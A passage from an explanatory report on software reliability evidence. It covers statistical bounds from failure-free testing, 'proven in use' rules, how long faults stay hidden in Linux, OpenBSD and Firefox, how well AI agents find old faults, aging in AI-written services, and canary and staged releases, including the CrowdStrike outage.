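Under this rule, a program that fails on the last demand of its first test gets a second test shorter than the first. Littlewood and Wright prefer the rule in the third column, which requires about a 99% chance that the program will handle the next 46 demands without failure. They chose 46 so that the first test would still be 4,602 demands long. Under their preferred rule, any failure makes the next test longer than the one before.

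The rules differ because a bound on p doesn't account for how high p might be in the remaining 1% of cases, whereas a prediction does. If all values of p are considered equally likely at the start, the expected failure probability after r failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 2). A first failure doubles this probability compared with having no failures, and it takes about twice as many demands in total to bring it back to the earlier level.

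Both rules assume the repaired program is exactly as reliable as the old one. Littlewood and Wright give no credit for removing the fault, because it may have been tiny. They also don't allow for the fix introducing a worse fault, though they acknowledge that a fully conservative rule would have to allow for that.

### What "proven in use" requires

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest, and sets out how engineers should develop software for each. Engineers sometimes want to use a familiar component that nobody has assessed under the standard. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) says that they may do so only if the component is "proven in use", and that the end user is responsible for making sure the safety system complies.

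*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the zero-failure formula to calculate how much history continuously running software would need at each level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
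| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million |

A popular product can accumulate these hours, but they count only under conditions that are very hard to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, which would seem to be plenty for level 3 if the hours met those conditions.

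The software must not have changed during the run. A new version needs a new record, unless somebody can show why the change doesn't matter. A team that releases code every day would have little time to build a record for any one version.

The new use must also match the old one, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs be identical, not just similar. Some products have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will stop doing its job when it does, however good its record. The problem is more basic for the operating system, because what it does can depend on every input since startup and its timing, and such a sequence will almost never occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone would show that past and future sequences follow the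 same distribution.

Engineers may not know all of a program's inputs. In one assessment, the developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Finally, the bound of 3/n failures per hour holds only if somebody detected and recorded every failure. If users report only one failure in ten, a run of n hours without a report supports a bound of 30/n, not 3/n. Most people who use ordinary software restart it when it goes wrong and don't report the failure, so a lack of complaints is much weaker evidence than a properly monitored test without failures.

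Loebl, in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013), recalls reviewing such a claim for the US nuclear regulator, from a company whose software had reportedly run for four or five decades without failure. Ladkin, in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), reports that people discussing the standard generally felt the statistical route was impractical because it needed an overwhelming amount of data.

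Ignoring a good record can also be a mistake. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes a company whose industrial sensors have had no software failures in decades. The software predates the current standard, which nominally requires the company to rewrite it before the sensors are used in a new safety-critical application. The new code would have almost no record of use.

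### Do statistics apply to software at all?

Some engineers reject these calculations altogether. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), published in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Daniels and Tudor argue that software faults are nothing like random hardware failures. The zero-failure formula assumes that a program has the same chance of success on every run. They say this assumption is usually false, because programs store information between runs and the world around them changes.

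One of their examples is a program that works 65,535 times in a row and then fails because its counter can go no higher. Another mishandles 29 February, as the billing program did, and fails after 35,040 hours without a failure. They also object to treating a million copies running for an hour each as equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, since the short runs can't show whether the program will fail in its second hour.

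The standard reply is that the randomness comes from the inputs, not from the program. Daniels and Tudor's side partly agrees. In a 2015 mailing-list exchange, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor accepted that the environment was random but said that the software was not, and therefore had no "reliability". Littlewood answered that the uncertainty lay in the software's interaction with the outside world, so their disagreement was partly about the word "reliability".

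The examples raise a more serious problem, which Ladkin answers by saying that the formula applies only to a series of independent trials, each beginning from the same state. If engineers clear the program's memory before every run, the counter never reaches its limit, and if they don't, the runs aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply. The leap-year program's record covers only past dates, so it justifies no confidence about future ones.

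This defends the mathematics, but it also rules out a lot of software. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, give reactor protection as a case where the mathematics applies, because demands are rare and one is unlikely to affect the next. A database that runs for months while its files grow is much closer to Daniels and Tudor's examples. Statisticians have more general models for such cases, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. But no model can supply information about conditions in which the software has never run.

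Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on careful requirements, formal proof and the aviation industry's development standard, DO-178C. They say that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to that standard or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements correctly. This wording excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini reply that 30 years of good experience is itself statistical evidence, and that Daniels and Tudor haven't worked out how much it proves about the next aircraft.

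Both sides agree that testing can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours before software enters service. They disagree about more modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini have the better case there, because the Sizewell B tests did what Daniels and Tudor's general argument suggests is rarely possible. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) takes a position between them. Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and engineers who do only what the standards require may miss chances to reduce risk.

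## How long do faults stay hidden in code already in use?

Version-control systems record every change to every line, so once somebody finds a fault, researchers can often look up when it entered the code and work out how long people ran the program without noticing it. These field records cover far more use than any test could, but include only the faults that somebody has found.

### Adams's 5,000-year faults

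Most fault records don't show how much people used the software. Derek Jones, who analyses software engineering data, complains that in most data sets the faults "just magically appear". His *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) describes Adams's 1984 study of IBM products as one of the few exceptions. IBM charged customers by machine usage, so Adams could estimate how often each fault caused a failure. For about a third of the faults, the estimate was one failure in 5,000 years.

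Adams used these rates to ask whether customers should install fixes for faults that had never affected them. Suppose a customer runs one machine for ten years. Fixing a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years would prevent 0.002 failures on average. But fixes sometimes add faults. If one fix in 100 adds a fault that causes one failure during those ten years, installing the fix would cause 0.01 failures on average, five times as many as it prevents.

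Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance comes from a small number of faults that cause frequent failures, and these show up early in a product's life. For most faults found after hundreds of months of use, the typical customer was better off waiting for a failure and then fixing its cause.

The advice makes sense if failures happen by chance, but it doesn't work for a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit. An attacker who knows about it can trigger it at will, however rarely it causes trouble in ordinary use.

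Early experience with a product can also be a poor guide to its later failures. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of conditions triggering its faults changed over that time.

### How researchers date a fault

Most of these studies measure a fault's lifetime from the change that introduced it to the fix. That includes repair time after developers knew about the fault, but this is usually the shorter part. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers handle faults in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), covers 6,946 faults that an automated testing system called syzbot reported and developers later fixed. The median time from the first crash to the patch was 35 days, although 13% took more than a year. These figures exclude 364 reports that were still open.

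The date a fault was introduced is harder to establish. Researchers usually find the commit that last changed the lines the fix replaced, and assume it introduced the fault. If somebody only reformatted a faulty line a year ago, the fault will look one year old, however long it has been there.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days. A fix often replaces lines from several commits. Counting from the most recent commit made the estimated average 347 days too short, while counting from a weighted average of the commit dates made it 117 days too long. The errors for individual vulnerabilities still had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the researchers used the method only for averages over at least 20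 vulnerabilities.

They then applied it to 11 open-source projects and found that vulnerabilities stayed in the code for four years on average. The average varied widely by project. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* reports about two years for Chromium, the code base behind Google's Chrome browser, and seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

### Does old code get safer?

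Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. They started with the version released in May 1998 and traced by hand 140 vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years. Of these, 87 were already in the May 1998 version.

Half of those 87 took more than 2.6 years to be found. The true median must be at least that long, because the old code probably contained other vulnerabilities that nobody had found by the end of the study. Statisticians call it censoring when observation ends before every fault has been found.

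At the end of the study, 61% of OpenBSD's lines still dated from the first version, and that version accounted for 62% of the vulnerabilities, so the old code had produced vulnerabilities roughly in proportion to its size. But the number found in that code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Eric Rescorla had earlier looked for such a decline in four other operating systems, and in three of them he found no convincing evidence of it.

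Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability growth models on their data. Only the Musa-Okumoto model fitted acceptably. On its curve, the reporting rate for the old code fell from one vulnerability every 20 days to one every 42. They estimate that 68% of the original vulnerabilities had been found, but that figure is hard to interpret because the model sets no finite total number of vulnerabilities.

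Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. The median vulnerability lifetime was 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox, but one in ten OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years. The 477 days can't be compared with Ozment and Schechter's 2.6 years, because Shi and colleagues dated each vulnerability from the latest change to the lines its fix altered, which makes lifetimes look shorter.

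In both programs, the number of vulnerabilities per line fell from release to release. The number per line of new code varied, with no clear improvement. The programs seem to have become safer because people kept removing old vulnerabilities, while new code was no better than before. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that part of the decline is an artefact of censoring. A vulnerability counts against a release only once somebody has found it, so the newest releases look cleanest partly because people have had the least time to examine them.

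Google engineers have found the same pattern in Android, where older code has fewer memory-safety faults per line, meaning faults in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Google (2024) describes vulnerabilities as having a half-life, so if half of them are gone after three years, half of the rest will be gone after six. The comparison is useful, but it assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find. Ozment and Schechter couldn't fit such a curve to their OpenBSD data.

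Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities developers fixed each year were getting older on average, partly because the code itself was getting older. But vulnerable code had a shorter life than other code, and in some projects the gap widened over time, which they suggest could indicate maturity. They also found that the introduction of fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, had not significantly shortened the lives of memory-related vulnerabilities.

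### The quiet period after a release

Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the most obvious ones are still there. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found a different pattern for vulnerabilities in 700 versions of 38 popular software packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. The median time from release to the first publicly disclosed vulnerability was 110 days. In 62% of versions, the first vulnerability took longer to emerge after release than the second took to emerge after the first.

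The effect is modest. If vulnerabilities turned up at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer one about half the time. The 700 versions also aren't independent, since a single vulnerability often affects several of them. Finding one vulnerability can help people find similar ones, so the second wait may be short for reasons unrelated to the release date.

They found that in 77% of cases, the first vulnerability also affected at least one earlier version. Users had therefore been running the faulty code since before the release, sometimes for years, without anybody disclosing the problem. If these faults had been easy to find, somebody would presumably have found them in the version that introduced them.

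Clark and colleagues conclude that, soon after a release, the discovery of vulnerabilities depends more on how well attackers know the code than on how good the code is. When a company reuses old code in a new product, attackers may already have spent years studying it. Age is reassuring about ordinary faults because use has already exposed many of them, but it is less reassuring about vulnerabilities because attackers have also had longer to look for them.

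### Twenty years of Linux kernel faults

The Linux kernel provides a much larger record, and it isn't limited to vulnerabilities. When kernel developers fix a fault, they can add a tag that identifies the commit that introduced it. Qu (2026) collected 125,183 of these tagged fixes, going back to 2005, in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, published on a venture capital fund's website. The faults stayed in the kernel for 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years and a maximum of 20.7 years.

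We can check the half-life idea against these figures. If every fault had the same chance of discovery each year, fault lifetimes would follow an exponential distribution. The right-hand column shows that distribution with an average of 2.1 years.

| | Qu's record | Exponential with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| Median lifetime | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Lasted more than 5 years | 13.5% | 9% |
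| Lasted more than 10 years | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Kernel developers found half of the faults much sooner than a constant half-life would predict, but nearly five times as many faults as predicted lasted more than ten years. A mixture of easy-to-find and hard-to-find faults would produce this pattern, which Adams's data would also lead us to expect. A half-life estimated from the first few years would therefore underestimate how many faults remain in ten-year-old code.

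One of the hard faults was a memory leak that a developer added to the kernel's networking code in 2006 while fixing something else. It stayed there for 19 years. The developer who fixed it could reproduce it by running a particular test script in a loop for about 20 minutes. Millions of machines ran the kernel in those years, but few did anything like that.

How long a fault lasted depended on where it was. Faults lasted an average of 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN bus, a network that connects components in vehicles, and 1.1 years in BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. Qu attributes the difference to how few people test niche protocols, and says BPF probably benefits from dedicated fuzzing. Race conditions, which cause a failure only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied only vulnerabilities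 and found no significant differences in how long different types lasted within a project.

Qu also reports that faults are now found much faster. Of the 1,033 kernel faults introduced in 2010, none was found within a year, compared with 69% of those introduced in 2022. The 2010 figure is hard to believe. The likely explanation is that tagging was rare around 2010, so quick fixes from that time are missing from the data. Only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix carry a proper tag.

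For fixes made in 2025 alone, the average lifetime was 2.8 years. That may be a better guide to today's kernel than 2.1 years, because the tagged record starts in 2005, so a fault fixed in 2007 could have a recorded lifetime of two years at most.

### Ordinary faults in 100 projects

The longest-lived kernel faults may have lasted partly because kernel programming is difficult. For *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 4,068 faults from 100 open-source projects, including the numerical library NumPy and the web framework Rails, in 22 programming languages. They built the collection to test AI agents, but it also shows how long ordinary faults last.

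For each project, they chose a past snapshot of the code that contained as many known faults as possible. At that point, the faulty lines had been unchanged for a median of 481 days. The developers fixed the faults a median of 293 days later.

The method over-represents long-lived faults. A fault that lasts two years is about 100 times as likely to be present on a given day as one that lasts a week, so any snapshot contains few of the faults that developers catch quickly. The 481 days is the age of the last edit to those lines, and the fault may be older. The figures therefore don't show how long a typical fault lasts from the day somebody wrote it.

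A new user of an established project still needs to know this, because most of the faults in the code on the day they install it have already survived for a year or more. Many would also matter to ordinary users, since 41% made the software produce wrong output, 28% involved checking its input, and 22% caused crashes or other trouble while running.

### What a count of reported faults measures

Suppose two companies sell identical programs with 100 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running, on average. One company has 500 customers and the other has 50,000. Each customer runs the program continuously and reports one failure in ten. After a year, the first company will have received reports of about one fault, and the second will have received reports of about 63.

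Jones argues that a lack of data on how people use software undermines most attempts to predict faults from source code. In Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026) and earlier posts on the same blog, Jones points out that users decide which parts of a program run and supply the inputs that trigger its mistakes. Researchers can almost never find out how many users there are or what they do, so they look for something peculiar about the code in which people reported faults, though that code may just be the most used.

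Jones gives the example of a study by Gu and colleagues of four open-source systems. A file was more likely to need a fix in the next release if developers had recently fixed a file that it called or that called it. Gu and colleagues think that mistakes spread between neighbouring files. Jones's alternative is that a fix shows that users are running that part of the program, so they are likely to trigger nearby faults too. Data on whole files can't show which explanation is right, because a file contains several functions and users may run only some of them.

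How long a fault stays hidden depends as much on how hard people look for it as on how much the code is used. In OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter found 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines in the code added or changed in version 2.4, compared with 8.6 in the original code. Version 2.4 introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Careless programming may explain the higher rate, but security software also attracts people who look for vulnerabilities. The reports don't record how many people looked or for how long.

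The same problem affects the comparison of Firefox with OpenBSD. Firefox had almost ten times the vulnerability density, but its vulnerabilities were shorter-lived. When many people examine a program, they tend to find more vulnerabilities and find them sooner, even if the code is no worse. Shi and colleagues accept that Firefox's greater popularity may have biased the comparison.

A rise in reported faults sometimes reflects only a change in the rules for counting them. In February 2024, the Linux kernel project took over assigning CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities, to faults in its own code. It assigns one to almost any fix for a weakness or an unexpected result. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of kernel CVEs then rose about tenfold. Anyone who judged quality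 by CVE counts would have concluded that the kernel had become about ten times worse.

### When AI searches old code

If the number of faults found depends on search effort, AI should uncover many old faults by making searching easier, whatever the quality of the code. To test how well agents do this, Lieret and colleagues gave each agent the 100 snapshots and asked it to find and fix as many faults as it could, without hints. They then used hidden tests to count how many of the 4,068 known faults it had fixed. The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of them.

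The agents' main difficulty was finding the faults. On 20 of the projects, the same model fixed 75.3% of them when it also received the original reports describing what was wrong. It fixed only 11% when given a list of the files involved, and 19% when given the exact line numbers. Larger projects were also harder. Without hints, the best agent fixed 13.4% of the faults in projects under 100,000 lines but only 1.2% in those over 500,000.

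A score of 4.7% still amounts to about 190 faults that the projects' developers had not yet fixed, at roughly $38 each. The agents got no credit for removing real faults that nobody has reported, so they may have done more useful work than the score reflects. But the fixes are public, and a model that had seen some of them in training would have had an advantage. The models tested are no longer the newest, so these scores shouldn't be taken as a limit.

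For someone who wants reassurance about old code, the share of faults a search finds matters more than the number. If an engineer expects 40 faults, and an agent with a 4.7% chance of finding and fixing each one finds none, the engineer should still expect about 38. If the agent's chance were 75% per fault, the engineer should expect ten. An AI's failure to find anything is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has measured how often it misses known faults in similar code.

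Specialised tools have much higher reported success rates, but on easier tasks. Qu trained a model to flag kernel commits likely to introduce a fault. On commits from 2024, it caught 92% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the others. Qu's figures imply that about half of the commits in the test were faulty. If only one in 20 were, about one alarm in five would be false, but the tool would still be useful. A more serious limitation is that the model learned from faults people had already found, and Qu acknowledges that it may miss new kinds.

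When a search turns up faults in a program that people have trusted for decades, the program may have been less reliable than its users believed, or it may have been reliable in ordinary use and vulnerable only to attackers. We can't tell which from the number of faults alone. A program with 1,000 of Adams's rarest faults would fail because of them only about once in five years on any one machine. If an AI found and fixed 500 of them, the machine would have one such failure about every ten years, and its owner might not notice the difference.

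The second reading fits the vulnerability records better. Clark and colleagues' packages were among the most popular in the world, and users had run many of the vulnerable lines through several releases without anyone finding the faults. The kernel's 19-year-old leak also needed conditions that ordinary use rarely produced. An attacker has a different operational profile. If the gyms' billing program let members choose their own start date, anybody who knew about the leap-year fault could crash it on any day by entering 29 February, even after 292,000 successful sign-ups.

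The faults in SWE-sweep better support the first reading. Developers and users eventually reported them as bugs, and a large share produced wrong output. Some users may have been getting wrong answers for months without noticing, so wherever nobody checked the results, the software was less reliable than its record suggested.

Age should therefore keep most of its value as evidence that code handles common tasks reliably, because use has already exposed the frequent faults and an AI search is likely to find mainly rare ones. Age is much weaker evidence that code can withstand attacks. Old code was protected partly by the time and skill needed to search it for faults, and that protection shrinks as searching takes less of both.

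Fixing every fault that a search finds can also cause failures, for the reason Adams gave. Suppose developers fix 500 of the 5,000-year faults, and one fix in 100 adds a fault that causes a failure every ten years. Each machine will then have one fewer failure per decade from the old faults and five more from the new ones. Fixing every vulnerability may well be worthwhile anyway, because an attacker needs only one. To decide which other faults to fix, developers would have to know how often each one causes a failure in real use, and Adams had that information only because IBM billed by the hour.

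## What do burn-in, soak tests and gradual release add?

A new version of a program has no field record, and its makers can't wait years for one. They can run it under load for a few days, then release it to a few users before everyone else. Hardware makers have a similar routine called burn-in, but the reason it works doesn't apply to software.

### The bathtub curve

The failure rate of most products starts high, drops over the first weeks or months, stays roughly level for most of their useful life, and climbs again as materials wear out. Engineers call a graph of this rate the bathtub curve because of its shape. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, explains the curve.

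The textbook *Burn-In Testing* attributes the early failures to variation in manufacturing. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 chips come off the production line with a weak connection and last only 50 hours on average. If the factory runs all 1,000 for a week before shipping them, about 19 of the 20 weak ones will fail before they reach customers. Burn-in removes most of the bad chips without improving any individual chip.

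Factories use heat and high voltage to make weak units fail sooner, according to IEEE's *Early Life*. In one of NIST's examples, an hour at 125°C ages a part as much as five and a half days at 25°C would.

The bathtub curve is only a rough guide, even for hardware. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* (2025) covers about 317,000 of its own drives. The company's 2013 data roughly fit the curve, but by 2025 the high early failure rate had almost disappeared. Drives in their first year failed at about 1.3% a year, and the rate peaked at 4.25% after more than ten years. Better drives are probably part of the reason, but Backblaze also buys drives differently now and retires some that still work.

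### What carries over to software

Every copy of a program is the same, so there are no weak copies to throw away. If 1,000 customers install a faulty program, all 1,000 have the fault, and a customer who replaces a crashed copy with a fresh one gets the same fault.

According to NIST's handbook, accelerated testing needs a physical process that stress can speed up. Software has no such process. Testers can send a program requests faster than users would, which brings forward any failure that depends on the number of requests, but not one that depends on the date, such as a failure on 29 February. Testers can set the clock to that date, but only if they think of it.

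New software often fails more in its first months than later, because users run into the common faults and programmers then fix them. The improvement depends on those fixes, since a program that crashes and restarts still has the same fault. A chip factory, by contrast, can throw out its failed chips without knowing what was wrong with them. But one software crash can lead to a fix for every customer.

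Software also has a partial counterpart to wear-out, the other end of the bathtub curve. A running program can accumulate temporary files, open connections and memory that it no longer needs. Engineers call the resulting slow decline "software aging". Restarting the program usually clears its memory, so the decline depends on the time since the last restart, and a ten-year-old program that restarted this morning may show none.

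### Soak tests

A soak test runs a program under sustained load for hours or days to reveal this kind of decline. Suppose a service handles 100 requests a second and fails to free one kilobyte of memory after each. In a one-minute test it loses 6 megabytes, which nobody would notice. But it loses 360 megabytes an hour, so a machine with 16 gigabytes available will run out after about 44 hours. A team that releases a new version every day restarts the service each time, so it might not see the failure until releases pause for a long weekend.

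A soak test of two or three days would find this leak. It wouldn't find one that was 50 times slower unless somebody was watching the trend in memory use instead of just waiting for a crash. It also wouldn't find a leak that occurs only when a request goes wrong in a particular way if the test never sends such a request. The Linux kernel's 19-year-old leak stayed hidden for a similar reason.

According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running large services, artificial load can exercise most of the code but does a poor job of reproducing the states of a real system, with its caches, returning users and sudden shifts in traffic.

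### AI-written services under load for 48 hours

Researchers usually judge AI-written programs by short functional tests, which can't reveal aging. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) ran four services, all written by the AI tool Bolt, for 50 hours, and memory use grew in every one.

In a later, larger experiment, described in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) had AI tools write four small services, each in three programming languages. The services were an image converter, a credit card manager, a monitor that lists running processes, and a checker that reports whether other services are online. They discarded any program that failed its functional tests and generated another from scratch. They then ran each of the 12 programs for 48 hours under a steady load.

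Memory use rose by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 12 runs. Seven of the programs also became slower and handled fewer requests per second during the test. These trends were often very small. The fastest growth in memory use was 4.4 megabytes an hour. At that rate, it would take about five months to fill the test machine's 16 gigabytes of memory from empty. Some of the slowdowns were less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond per hour.

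It isn't certain that the tested programs caused the growth, because Santos and colleagues measured memory for the whole machine, including the operating system and background programs. This other software may have contributed, since memory rose with all three versions of the process monitor even though a review of their source code found no clear way for them to keep accumulating data. Google advises engineers to avoid whole-machine measurements when judging a new version, because other software can affect them. Running the machine for 48 hours without the tested programs would show how much of the growth comes from elsewhere.

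In other cases there is an explanation in the code. The Python version of the credit card manager keeps each new pair of phone and card numbers in memory and never deletes any. The test reused a limited set of values, so it may have caused only a little of this memory growth. Real customers would supply new values every day, so the program might age much faster in service than it did in the experiment.

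Bolt generated the JavaScript programs, ChatGPT the Python ones and Gemini the Rust ones. Memory use generally grew more slowly in the Rust programs, but this could be because of the language, the model or the libraries.

For comparison, Santos and colleagues found three human-written Python projects that did similar jobs and gave them the same treatment.

| Service, in Python | Memory growth, AI-written (MB per hour) | Memory growth, human-written (MB per hour) |
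|---|---|---|
| Image converter | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Process monitor | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Online checker | 2.8 | 5.0 |

Memory use grew faster with the human-written program in all three pairs. The human-written online checker also slowed down by about 4 milliseconds an hour, while the AI-written one showed no clear slowdown. Three pairs are too few to conclude that AI-written programs age better, especially since the human-written projects were not exact equivalents and may do more. But the results don't support the idea that only AI-written code ages.

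### Shadow running

Shadow running tests a new version on real requests without affecting users. Engineers send incoming requests to both versions, but users receive only the old version's answers. The new version's answers go to the engineers or are discarded. Meta does this before a new version reaches production, as KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*.

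The inputs match the operational profile much better than invented ones do, at least for features that already exist. Engineers can also check correctness quickly by comparing each output with the old version's, which is especially useful for a rewrite that isn't supposed to change what the program does. But the comparison won't reveal an error that both versions make, such as when an old billing program and its replacement mishandle leap years in the same way.

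Shadow running is harder for a program that changes something outside itself. A shadow copy of a payment system must not charge customers a second time, but if engineers disconnect it from the card companies, they can't test that connection. The two versions may also interfere with each other. Google gives the example of a shared cache, where the live version has already fetched data that the new version requests, so the new version looks faster than it is. *FIRE* (2026) deals with the more serious risk that repeated requests from a version still under review will reach services that real users depend on.

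Shadow running also can't show how users would react to the new version, because they never see its answers. If a new search page would confuse people into clicking the same button five times, the shadow copy won't receive those clicks.

### What a canary release can rule out

In a canary release, a small share of real users get the new version while engineers compare it with the old one. Google notes that if a new version fails on 20% of the requests it handles but receives only 5% of all requests, 1% of all requests will fail, instead of the 20% that would fail if it were released to everyone at once.

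Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, and the new version gets 1% of them for one day and completes all 10,000 without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 300 sessions a day would fail once everybody had the new version.

A fault that breaks one session in 10,000 has a 37% chance of causing no failures during this canary. After full release, it would break about 100 sessions a day. To rule out failure rates above 3 in a million, the engineers would have to keep the canary at 1% for 100 days.

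Some sessions fail whichever version is running, perhaps because a connection drops. If one in 1,000 normally fails, a canary of 10,000 sessions should have about 10 failures, give or take three. A new fault that caused three more couldn't be distinguished from chance, but it would cause 300 extra failures a day after full release.

The sessions also have to be representative. A canary that runs at night may miss faults that appear only under heavy load, and one that runs on a single day may miss faults that appear only on other dates. Engineers usually judge a canary by crashes, error messages and response times, so it could send out thousands of wrong invoices and still pass.

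Frequent releases make the problem worse. Google strongly recommends running one canary at a time, because overlapping ones are hard to tell apart. A team that follows this advice and releases 20 times a day can test each version for at most 72 minutes. With the same traffic, that gives about 500 sessions, which, if all succeed, rule out only failure rates above 6 in 1,000. Teams whose AI agents produce many changes a day will have to either accept this weak evidence or combine many changes into each release, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a failure.

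Canaries are still worthwhile, because many bad releases fail much more often than that. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users.

### Staged rollout

After the canary, a staged rollout gradually expands the new version's use. Suppose the team raises its share of sessions from 1% to 10% on the second day and 50% on the third. A fault that breaks one session in 10,000 should cause about one failure on the first day and ten on the second, so the engineers will almost certainly see it before half of their users get the new version. If all 610,000 sessions on the new version over the three days succeed, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 5 in a million.

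Each stage needs a waiting period, which engineers call "bake time". KL and colleagues say that some problems at Meta appear only after hours of traffic, but no stage can last indefinitely because other releases are waiting. Meta's system compares the machines that have the new version with similar ones that don't, so that the evening rush doesn't cause a false alarm. If the new version looks worse, most of the company's release systems automatically restore the old one.

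The smallest stages often have too little traffic for a meaningful comparison, so Meta lets engineers skip some checks there to avoid false alarms from random variation. Engineers who get many false alarms stop investigating them and may eventually remove the check. In one year, Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for the faults that Meta's checks miss.

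### CrowdStrike's unstaged channel

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon. The company released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters and finally to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released files specifying which patterns of behaviour the program should look for without staging, to protect customers quickly against new attacks.

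In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of its software that could handle a new type of pattern. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these patterns had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm as long as the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then didn't need a 21st value. Every pattern in the tests had a wildcard there. So did the four patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April, which all worked.

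At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that did use the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, which protected only computers that had not yet received it. KL and colleagues put the number of crashed computers at 8.5 million. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations to be online again.

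CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test from March, an automatic validator and the success of the earlier patterns. The validator was built on the wrong assumption that the program would supply 21 values. The earlier patterns had worked for more than four months on a huge number of computers, but that use never involved the 21st field, just as the gyms' four good years included no sign-ups on 29 February.

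A canary release to a hundred computers would almost certainly have caught this fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a certain kind of communication between programs. Even a single test machine would probably have been enough, but CrowdStrike did not run each new pattern through the program before sending it out.

CrowdStrike regarded these files as configuration data, not code. The distinction hardly matters for reliability, because new data can make a program run in ways it never has before. The company has since added a canary stage for the files, followed by releases to gradually larger groups with waiting periods between them. Customers can also choose when to receive the files. These measures delay protection against new attacks, which the fast channel existed to deliver quickly.

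### Waiting for other people to go first

Users can add their own stage by waiting to install a new version. Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, makes this a rule. New packages go into a collection called "unstable" and later move to "testing", which eventually becomes the next official release. Debian Wiki's *Debian Testing* gives the wait as 2 to 10 days, depending on how urgent the update is. To move, the package must also work with the same types of processor as before, leave other packages installable and introduce no new release-critical bugs.

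Debian's usual wait in December 2025 was five days, or two for packages with substantial automated tests, according to a mailing-list exchange with wRAR (2025), *Question about tracker page for dante*. Debian's published rules for an earlier release also lengthened the wait if a package caused automated tests to fail.

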